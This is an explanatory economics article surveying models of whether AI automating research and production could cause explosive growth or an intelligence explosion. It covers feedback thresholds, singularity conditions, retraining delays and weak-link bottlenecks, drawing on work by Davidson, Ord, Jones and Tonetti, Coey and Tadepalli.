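- Human researchers communicate slowly, whereas a larger budget for AI research can buy one large, closely connected system instead of many separate minds. This would raise λ.
- As research has expanded, the average ability of researchers seems to have fallen. A company can run many copies of its best model instead. An estimate that corrects for the falling ability of human researchers puts r for the whole economy at about three fifths.
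- Ideas have run out more slowly in computing than elsewhere. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests an r of about 5 if the industry owed nothing to advances in other fields.

However, some research depends on experiments that have to happen one after another, or on information that only real economic activity produces. Firms may also have little reason to fund inventions if AI makes them arrive very quickly, because an innovator earns profits only until someone else invents something better. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which automating one stage of research discourages investment in the next stage, and growth slows.

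Explosive growth is easier to reach if machines can also replace workers fairly well in production. When σ in production is one, r only has to exceed labour's share of output, about two thirds, because each improvement in technology also allows more machines to be built. The estimate of one third is still too low, and three fifths is just below the threshold.

### Technological and economic feedback

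The analysis so far has covered one kind of technology at a time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several kinds, where advances in one field make research in others more productive. They define explosive growth as growth that is faster than exponential. Korinek, one of the four authors, did this research at the University of Virginia and now heads economic studies of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute.

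In the benchmark model, AI can do a share of the tasks that workers used to do in each of four activities: fY in making goods and services, fS in improving AI software, fH in improving computer hardware, and fA in all other research. Within each activity, σ is one. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar of hardware provides, and how much the economy spends on hardware.

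If AI labour rises by one percent, research effort in software rises by fS percent, and software eventually improves by fS·rS percent. Hardware improves by fH·rH percent in the same way. Both improvements add directly to AI labour, forming the technological feedback loop.

The economic feedback loop goes through output. More AI labour making goods raises output by fY percent once firms have invested in the buildings and equipment to match. Other research improves technology in the rest of the economy by fA·rA percent, and investment magnifies this to fA·rA/(1 − α) percent, where α is capital's share of output. Spending on chips then rises in proportion to output, and the extra chips run more AI.

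Adding everything up gives the total increase in AI labour that results from the original one percent. Growth is explosive if that total is greater than one:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1 − α) > 1.

With the values the authors use, this becomes approximately

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1.

The 5 is the high return to research on semiconductors. The 0.53 is consistent with an r of about one third for the rest of the economy and a labour share a little above 60 percent. The next table gives the share of tasks AI would have to do for growth to become explosive, depending on where AI does them.

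| Where AI does the tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all four activities | 7.53f | 13% |
| Equally in software and hardware research only | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Equally in goods production and other research only | 1.53f | 65% |
| Software research only | f | More than 100% |

The 13 percent figure is the paper's most surprising result, and it comes mainly from hardware. When AI does 13.3 percent of the tasks everywhere, hardware research contributes 0.66 of the total of one. Without the hardware term, the threshold would be about 40 percent. Without the software term as well, it would be 65 percent, not far from the three quarters in the earlier model.

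In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. The coefficients above give a ratio of five for that comparison, and about ten when hardware research is compared with research outside computing.

Each increase in automation raises growth by more than the last, because the gains feed back into further research. If each round of feedback returns half of the previous gain, the total is twice the original gain. If each round returns nine tenths, the total is ten times the original, and if each returns the whole gain, the total grows without limit. In one model, automating about 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

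### How the simulation reaches a singularity in six years

In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in the other activities. Automating software research alone contributes 1 to the total, which is exactly the threshold for explosive growth. The automation elsewhere adds 0.25 from hardware research, 0.05 from goods production and 0.03 from other research. This brings the total to 1.33, above the threshold, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

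The formula for a single technology gives a rough check on this date. Suppose the combined loops behave like one technology with an r of 1.33. According to the column, the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and g is 1.1. With these values, the formula gives 3.7 years to reach infinity if λ is one and 6.2 years if λ is 0.6. This calculation ignores the differences between the four activities, but it suggests that the six-year estimate comes largely from the fast starting pace, since halving that pace would double the time.

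Output could take much longer to diverge in an economy that barely passes the threshold. If λ exceeded β by 0.25 and growth started at 4 percent a year, the formula would give a wait of a century. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only just strong enough. Growth starts to accelerate at 13 percent in the model, but dramatic change may therefore still be decades away.

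### How far to trust the thresholds

Davidson and colleagues took their values for the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of algorithmic progress in language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The chess program Stockfish provides separate evidence on software research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures Stockfish's progress by its Elo rating, the standard score for playing strength. It converts rating gains into efficiency gains by comparing them with the effect of faster hardware, and counts 99 extra points as a doubling of efficiency. It measures research effort by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, the network developers use to test changes to the program.

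This record is unusually detailed, with daily figures for effort and 255 measurements of progress. But tests per day measure computing as well as human thought, and a new method of evaluating positions with a small neural network caused a sudden jump in 2020. It is also hard to know how far results from one chess program apply to general-purpose AI.

The value of rS matters because software research on its own is close to the threshold. Forethought reports an r of 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. If rS were 0.8, the total in the six-year simulation would fall from 1.33 to 1.13. Growth would still be explosive, but the single-technology formula would give a wait of 8 to 13 years instead of 4 to 6. If rS were below 0.67, growth would not be explosive.

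The 13 percent threshold is less sensitive to software but more sensitive to chips. Forethought notes that the r of 5 comes from all the resources that go into hardware research. It assumes that thinking accounts for only 60 percent of those resources, which would reduce r for thinking alone to about 3 and raise the threshold from 13 to 18 percent.

It is also hard to tell whether the economy has reached 13 percent. AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. And when σ is one, the share of tasks that AI does equals its share of what firms spend on those tasks, so a simple count of tasks would be misleading. If AI did 13 percent of the work in goods production, firms would be spending about 8 percent of GDP on AI labour. Trammell and Korinek put all US spending on information-processing equipment in 2024 at less than 2 percent of GDP. The comparison is rough,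 because buying equipment is not the same as paying for AI labour, but it suggests that production was still some way below the threshold. It doesn't cover chip research, where automation would matter most.

The benchmark model also holds the automation shares fixed. As AI improves, it will presumably be able to do more tasks, which would strengthen the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect by letting progress in AI research expand the range of research tasks that AI can perform. With fixed shares, the condition shows what would follow from a given amount of automation, but not whether AI would reach that amount.

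The assumption that σ is one probably lowers the thresholds more than any other. With σ at one, enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour, even in activities where people still do 87 percent of the tasks. If σ is below one, the human tasks become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

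## Whether accelerating progress must run to infinity

When AI does all the research in Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. A sceptic could reasonably take this as a sign that the whole argument is flawed. Ord traces the infinity to two simplifications in the equation, which raises technology to a fixed power and lets every improvement take effect at once. Without them, progress can still accelerate enormously, but it usually doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

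### Acceleration without an end date

With a fixed stock of chips, Jones's equation gives exponential growth if r is exactly one and growth to infinity in finite time if r is even slightly higher.

Economists use a power of A mainly because it is convenient and covers many cases. Ord replaces it with a general function, dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to pass every finite level is the sum of these small waits:

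t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level A₀ to infinity.

Ord's blow-up condition is that this integral is finite (and that f stays above zero, so that progress never stalls). This means the total wait for all future gains must be finite.

Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting this condition. All it needs is a growth rate, f(A)/A, that rises without limit. The equation dA/dt = A·log A is an example. Its solution is

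A(t) = A₀^(e^t),

which economists and mathematicians call double-exponential growth. A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four. It is nevertheless finite on every date.

Ord suggests that such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. But few equations behave this way. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 makes growth singular again, and some duplication of effort could slow growth to below exponential. Ord would consider this case minor if feedback in AI research were instantaneous.

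### The time around the loop

A better algorithm improves AI's own research only after someone has tested it and put it into a working system. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the "generation time". The howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in steps, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second.

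The steps in AI development vary far more in how long they take. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months to improve results, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, feedback through software has the shortest delays, and feedback through chip production has the longest because new factories must be built.

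Suppose two companies each start with an AI of capability 2. The first produces a new generation every three months, and each generation squares the capability of the last. The second adds only one unit of capability per generation. Its first new generation also takes three months, but each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Cycles completed | Fixed cycle: months elapsed | Fixed cycle: capability | Halving cycle: months elapsed | Halving cycle: capability |
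|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 256 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 65,536 | 5.63 | 6 |
| 8 | 24 | about 10^77 | 5.98 | 10 |

The second company's waits add up to six months, so it completes infinitely many cycles in that time and passes every finite level. The first company never reaches infinity, because it completes only a finite number of cycles before any given date.

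The example also shows that the infinity may mean little in practice. One second before the six months are up, the second company has reached a capability of only 25, and its current cycle lasts just under a second. Going any higher would require even shorter cycles, and no real training run could be that short.

Ord proves a general version of this result. When feedback comes in steps, growth is singular if and only if the sum of the cycle times is finite and the sum of the gains is infinite. Larger gains cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the first cycle took 3 months, the second 3/2, the third 3/3 and so on, a thousand cycles would take about 22 months and a million about 43, but the total would grow without limit, so growth could not be singular.

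The doubling time can therefore be misleading. The first company's capability doubles in three months, then in six weeks, then in about three weeks. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same, and capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

A fixed delay has the same effect in Jones's equation. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) let an improvement add to AI research labour only after a delay, and proved that any fixed delay removes the singularity. In their example, r is about 1.39, the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, and the starting pace is roughly one doubling every four and a half months. Without a delay, the model reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay and no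 progress just before the start, solving their equation gives only a tenfold improvement by then, and a thousandfold one after about 33 months.

Growth still becomes extremely fast later. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles every D·ln 2/ln r months, which is 6.4 months here, so the value of A is squared about twice a year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit of the same form by asking how a small extra gain grows over successive generations of AI. Hiring researchers or buying computing power makes the gain grow faster, but only until the length of the development cycle becomes the constraint. To speed it up further, companies would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

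The proof by Li and colleagues applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay. Some improvements, such as better prompts, can take effect almost immediately. Ord thinks such gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about AI rather than a mathematical result.

### The delay from retraining

Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. The research organisation Forethought examined how this would affect a software intelligence explosion in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note it describes as rough.

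On the note's central assumptions, AI software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one further doubling to train an equally good model with half the computing, rather than to train a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more if the feedback is very strong, since two doublings might then be needed where one would have been enough.

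A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI takes over AI research while a training run still lasts 100 days, and that algorithms then double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. In one version, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead, software reaches infinity after 10 months with retraining.

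The 20 percent estimate is lower because it assumes companies have already been shortening their training runs as AI took over more of the research. It therefore fits gradual automation better, while the spreadsheet fits a sudden jump. Forethought tentatively concludes that retraining would not prevent acceleration, but would probably keep an explosion from finishing in under ten months. It could finish sooner if training runs had already shrunk to a month or less, or if improvements that need no retraining turned out to be large.

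Both calculations still allow infinite growth because they let training time fall towards zero. Ord expects the generation time to reach some minimum instead. Suppose each generation is 50 percent better than the last, and companies cut the cycle from a year to a month but no further. Annual progress would rise from a factor of 1.5 to about 130 and then stay there. Ord thinks an explosion might follow roughly this path. Growth would be steadily exponential at a human pace, accelerate as the cycle shortens, become exponential again at a much faster machine pace, and finally level off.

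### What an infinite answer means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date.

People who model intelligence explosions do not expect progress to become infinite. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues treat the infinity in their model as a sign that their equation has stopped applying, rather than a forecast. Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity often shows that a theory has left something out and that some other process must take over before the infinity is reached.

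A model can break down before the date when it reaches infinity and still correctly predict large gains. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 9.2 years, but AI becomes a thousand times more efficient within the first 6.3. If the equation stopped applying at that point, it would be wrong about the last three years but would still have correctly predicted the thousandfold gain.

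This defence is reasonable, but it means the models cannot show how far acceleration would go. Researchers cannot settle this in advance by measurement, because the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, and they can measure f only over the range that AI has already covered. Ord regards high returns over that range as limited evidence for an explosion. A rising growth rate does not guarantee a blow-up either. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and kept climbing by 10 percentage points each month, progress would be faster than exponential but would remain finite at every date.

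The answer also depends on what A measures. Programmers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, which has risen roughly in a straight line. The same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Taking a logarithm can therefore turn accelerating growth into steady growth, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

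Some quantities could become infinite without anything strange happening. An AI system that stops making mistakes on some kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate has only risen to 100 percent. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but the system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality.

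### More researchers or better ones

Ord more precisely calls an efficiency explosion a "labour explosion", because the same chips run more and more AI researchers, each no better than before. Unlimited labour of this kind would solve many problems, but perhaps not those where nobody has a clear way to grade the answer. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Ord concludes that even infinite efficiency would not guarantee an AI more capable than people at everything.

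That weakens the inference from these models to superhuman intelligence. Even as a lower bound, they do not show how much intelligence would rise, and Ord thinks a proper model of an intelligence explosion still needs to be developed.

### How high a ceiling might be

Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
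- The Sun provides only so much energy, and expansion to other stars would be slow.
- Silicon chips may run out of improvements far below what physics allows.
- Neural networks may do the same, even with the best possible training.
- Training data contains little about some subjects, including much that people know but never write down.
- The first AI systems to improve themselves may have flaws that stop the process early.

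These ceilings could be very far apart, so an explosion could end well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Some of them could also move. Burtsev models research that gets infinitely hard as AI approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve. Under the simplest assumptions, if the feedback starts at twice the strength needed for gains to amplify, amplification ends halfway to that limit. A major scientific advance could then raise the limit and restart amplification.

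In an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, and that progress might flatten off as research grew more complex. He still considers an explosion credible, but he also worries about a much less dramatic outcome. If AI made its own development ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

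A ceiling on AI progress therefore would not by itself make AI's effects as small as the tool model implies. In that model, the work people still do limits the productivity gain, which was about 23 percent even in the earlier case where AI helped with every task in the economy. If AI's efficiency levelled off after ten doublings, the chips that once ran 1,000 AI researchers would run about a million. To keep AI's effects as small as in the tool model, progress would have to stop early, or people would have to remain necessary for enough of the work.

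## Weak links that could hold growth down

The 13 percent threshold in the benchmark model of Davidson and colleagues holds only if plentiful AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. Many economists doubt that it can, and expect the tasks that people still do to be weak links that hold growth down. This is the main economic argument against explosive growth in the wider economy, and Charles Jones is one of its leading proponents.

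### What a free task is worth

Divide the economy's tasks into those that AI makes free and all the others. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one half, the task model's formula for output becomes

1/Y = a/X + b/Z,

where X is the amount of the first group of tasks, Z is the amount of the second, and a and b are fixed weights. The formula works like a journey with two legs, where 1/Y is the total time. In a competitive economy, each leg's share of the total equals that group's share of spending. So if the first group accounts for a share s of spending, the second leg is (1 − s)/Y. Now let X grow without limit. The first leg disappears, which leaves

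1/Y_new = (1 − s)/Y, or Y_new/Y = 1/(1 − s).

For other values of σ below one, Jones and Tonetti show that the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table gives the resulting size of the economy as a multiple of its original size.

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
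| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. In his May 2026 Stanford talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer. His calculation uses a σ of 0.5. With 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their March 2026 draft, the gain is under 1 percent.

Jones has also considered much broader automation. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates in the published version of the essay on the subject that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs. This matches the table's entry for a σ of 0.2.

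Most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be freed. When σ is one half, freeing 90 percent of the economy multiplies output by ten, and freeing 90 percent of the rest multiplies it by ten again.

The formula behind these figures holds the amount of other work fixed, but people who used to write software could do something else. If they and their equipment were just as productive elsewhere, the gain with σ at one half would be 1/(1 − s)², so infinite software would add 4 percent instead of 2, and freeing half the economy would quadruple output instead of doubling it. Programmers would need time to become equally good electricians, for example, so the gain would probably fall between the two estimates at first. The gain from software remains small after this correction, but the 19 percent for all cognitive labour looks low as a long-run estimate.

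### Evidence that tasks are complements

All of this depends on σ being well below one. Economists have more often estimated how easily capital replaces labour than σ itself. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should, if anything, overstate σ, because they include firms' ability to automate whole tasks.

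Spending on computers also suggests that computing cannot easily replace other inputs. If it could, firms would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it became cheaper. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. These figures date from 2024, before much of the boom in AI data centres, and cover machines that could do far fewer kinds of work than current AI.

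### Machines that improve faster than people

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti studied American private business since 1950 and five industries within the economy: agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. They split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement).

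The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains unrelated to particular tasks. For private business since 1950, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. This matches the official figure. The gap between machines' and workers' rates of improvement was at least 3 points in every industry and 9.5 points in computers.

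A low baseline makes some sense because the official data already exclude gains from better education, and a graduate without a computer is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

Better machines would have added little to productivity growth if firms had used them only for tasks that machines already did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but the other two thirds would have held output back.

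The weakest part of this work is its measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. It estimated that machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and workers drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

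The estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more in January and lowered it to 3 in March. In February, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of past growth to automation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 87 percent, since the share depends on the start date and industries, but none of these numbers is settled.

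### A growth model with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then built a model in which automation speeds up research as well as production. Ideas accumulate according to Jones's equation with λ at one and β at three, so r, the returns to research, is one third. A fixed fraction of the economy's output pays for research. New ideas improve machines quickly but improve people by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks. Output then grows faster, which pays for more research and more automation.

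They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines of every kind, including robots that lay bricks or change bandages, improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

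In a May talk, Jones presented newer results than those in the March draft. If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only about 2.6 percent by 2075. Income is 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 15 percent above it in 2060. If Moore's Law applies everywhere, growth rises from 4.7 percent in 2020 to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income is 3.2 times its old trend level in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050.

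The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth at more than twice its historical rate, so its dates are better read as years counted from whenever machines everywhere start improving like computers. Growth reaches 13 percent after two decades.

What happens eventually depends on whether people remain necessary for any task. The March draft considers three possibilities.

| Tasks that people still do in the long run | Past automation continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
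|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Growth explodes, but the path looks ordinary for about 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| 3% of tasks for ever | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

The middle row depends on the total strength of the feedback, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. The feedback strength is 0.95 with the past rate of automation and about 2 with Moore's Law everywhere. Slightly faster automation would therefore make growth explode even in the conservative case, though only in the distant future. Even at a strength of 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the remaining human tasks limit output until machines have taken over almost all of them.

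### Jones's own view

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even with weak links slowing its effects. The talk's summary is that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" In an essay of the same title (2026), Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but says the large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Self-driving cars are Jones's example of how long a single link can take. They did well in a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005 and were still spreading more than twenty years later.

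Jones also takes seriously the idea that growth may not accelerate at all. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer. Perhaps each of those inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on one impressive technology, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could do every task, since none of the earlier ones could.

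### Which assumptions make the result slow

The economist's model and the AI optimist's forecast differ more in their assumptions about AI than in their logic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists five features of the Jones and Tonetti model that may not hold. Coey wrote about the January draft, but the March draft has the same structure.

The model assumes that a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in reality a bottleneck attracts investment because whoever removes it can earn a great deal. This seems the most important of Coey's objections for the economy as a whole. As other tasks become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the few that people still do, which increases the reward for automating them. High rewards don't guarantee success, though. Labour in hospitals and schools has been expensive for decades, and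 much of it still hasn't been automated.

The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI faster than everything else. Davidson and colleagues separate AI software from other technology, which is one reason they find much stronger feedback.

Coey's third point is that AI might change λ and β in the research equation by helping scientists search past work and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti hold both fixed at values estimated from human research.

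Coey would also add digital workers as an input separate from people and machines, with a supply that grows through investment in AI. The existing model already lets machines fully replace people within a task, so the addition would matter only if digital workers multiplied or improved faster than other machines.

The last objection is that people and machines often do a task together. In the model, better computers never make people better at the tasks they still perform, so human work improves by only 0.5 percent a year. If AI raised that to 2 percent, growth in the pessimistic case would settle at 2 percent instead of 0.5. Living standards would be much higher after a century, but growth would not be explosive.

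Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them. The list identifies where the slow-growth result could fail but doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but disputes the timing. The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Later bottlenecks would be energy and similar limits rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The post's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. It extends this trend to physical work, which is doubtful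 because mathematics has long been easier to automate than walking.

### How fast automation would have to advance

Davidson and colleagues proved that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The task model gives an idea of the speed required. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain. If x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and capital's share of income is stable, then

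growth in output per person ≈ x/(1 − σ),

plus whatever people gain by getting better at their work. With σ at 0.3, the past rate of 1.7 percent a year gives growth of 2.4 percent. Growth of 10 percent would require machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks every year, and growth of 30 percent would require 21 percent. Even the computer industry has managed only 4.2 percent.

A constant x gives only steady growth. For growth to be faster than exponential, x has to keep rising, and output can become infinite only if the human share of tasks falls to zero. AI could produce this pattern if each increase in the supply of AI labour also let AI do more kinds of work.

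Suppose each doubling of AI labour automates a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do. With σ at 0.3, bottlenecks have no lasting effect if that fraction is at least 38 percent, because effective labour then grows as fast as AI labour. Explosive growth requires a smaller fraction. In the benchmark model, growth is explosive if a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises effective labour by a little over 0.13 percent in production and in every kind of research. If bottlenecks are equally severe in all of these, each doubling has to automate about 6 percent of the remaining human tasks, or about 17 percent without the strong feedback from research on computer hardware.

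For a rough comparison, Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, or nearly 27 doublings. Between 1975 and 2023, the human share of private-business tasks fell from 45 to 19 percent, by Jones and Tonetti's measure. That means about 3 percent of the remaining tasks were automated per doubling, half the lower threshold. AI may do better because it can learn many more kinds of work than earlier computers could. But the calculation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is optimistic. Bottlenecks within AI research may be weaker or stronger than those in the whole economy, and an explosion in software could start before most other work changed.

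### Evidence that could decide between them

GDP may be a poor guide to the economy's long-run path for a long time. If past patterns continue, the model's three long-run futures are indistinguishable in GDP data for about 75 years, even though one ends in explosive growth and another in near-stagnation. Only progress like Moore's Law across the whole economy would show up in the growth figures within a decade.

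The rate of automation, x, would be more informative. Researchers could repeat the ChatGPT exercise with human experts and direct observation of firms, then track x from year to year. A sustained rise from 2 percent to 7 percent or more would support the optimists, especially if it included physical and personal care work. If AI became excellent at computer work while x for the whole economy stayed near 2 percent, Jones would look right about the delay.

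Spending on AI provides another test. If AI remains confined to certain tasks, its share of the economy should eventually fall as it gets cheaper, just as computers' share did after 2000. A share that kept rising for many years despite falling prices would suggest that AI was taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the weak links. A few years of heavy investment would not show this, because computers' share also rose during the dot-com boom.

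Wages can help show which tasks still need people. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones thinks this is because reading scans is only part of the job, so automating it makes the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job. If pay fell across many occupations while output grew quickly, people would no longer be the scarce input.

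## When human researchers stop being the limit on AI research

In AI research today, people choose the direction and AI does a growing part of the work. That could change long before AI removes the weak links in hospitals or on building sites, because so much of AI research is done on computers. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation, modelled how it might change in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In his model, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, AI research can keep accelerating itself only if AI continues both to take over more of the tasks and to need less computing power to run.

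### Capability and efficiency

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, found that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli lets progress in AI change the first two. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. If A is the level of AI technology, then

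human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

work per unit of computing = c · A^η

A one percent improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by μ (mu) percent and gives the same chips η (eta) percent more AI labour. The tasks are complements, so σ is below one, and research effort feeds into Jones's equation with the usual λ for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. A software intelligence explosion then requires both

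λ·η > β and λ·μ > (1 − σ)·β.

The first condition requires each advance to add AI labour faster than it makes the next advance harder, after allowing for duplicated work. The second requires AI to take over human tasks fast enough that those left to humans do not hold back the rest of the research, and it is easier to meet when σ is high.

The table shows how much research gets done, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, if σ is 0.5.

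| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equals the human staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of research tasks, making it cheaper soon stops helping. Even unlimited AI labour would only quadruple the amount of research, because the same people would still have to do the other half.

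Extending AI to more tasks without making it cheaper fails for a different reason. When AI labour only equals the human staff, it makes no difference whether AI can do 50 percent of the tasks or 99 percent. The company has to spread a fixed amount of computing over more tasks, so its total labour doesn't increase. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

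### Acceleration while people still do some of the work

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research done only by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, yet technology can still become infinite at a finite date.

Suppose λ and β are both one, σ is 0.5, η is 1.2 and μ is 0.6, which meets both conditions. AI starts out able to do half the tasks. After technology has doubled ten times, people are still essential for 0.8 percent of them. Each one percent improvement then takes 1,024 times as much research as at the start. But the ceiling that human tasks place on research and the supply of AI labour have both risen 4,096-fold, so growth can keep accelerating.

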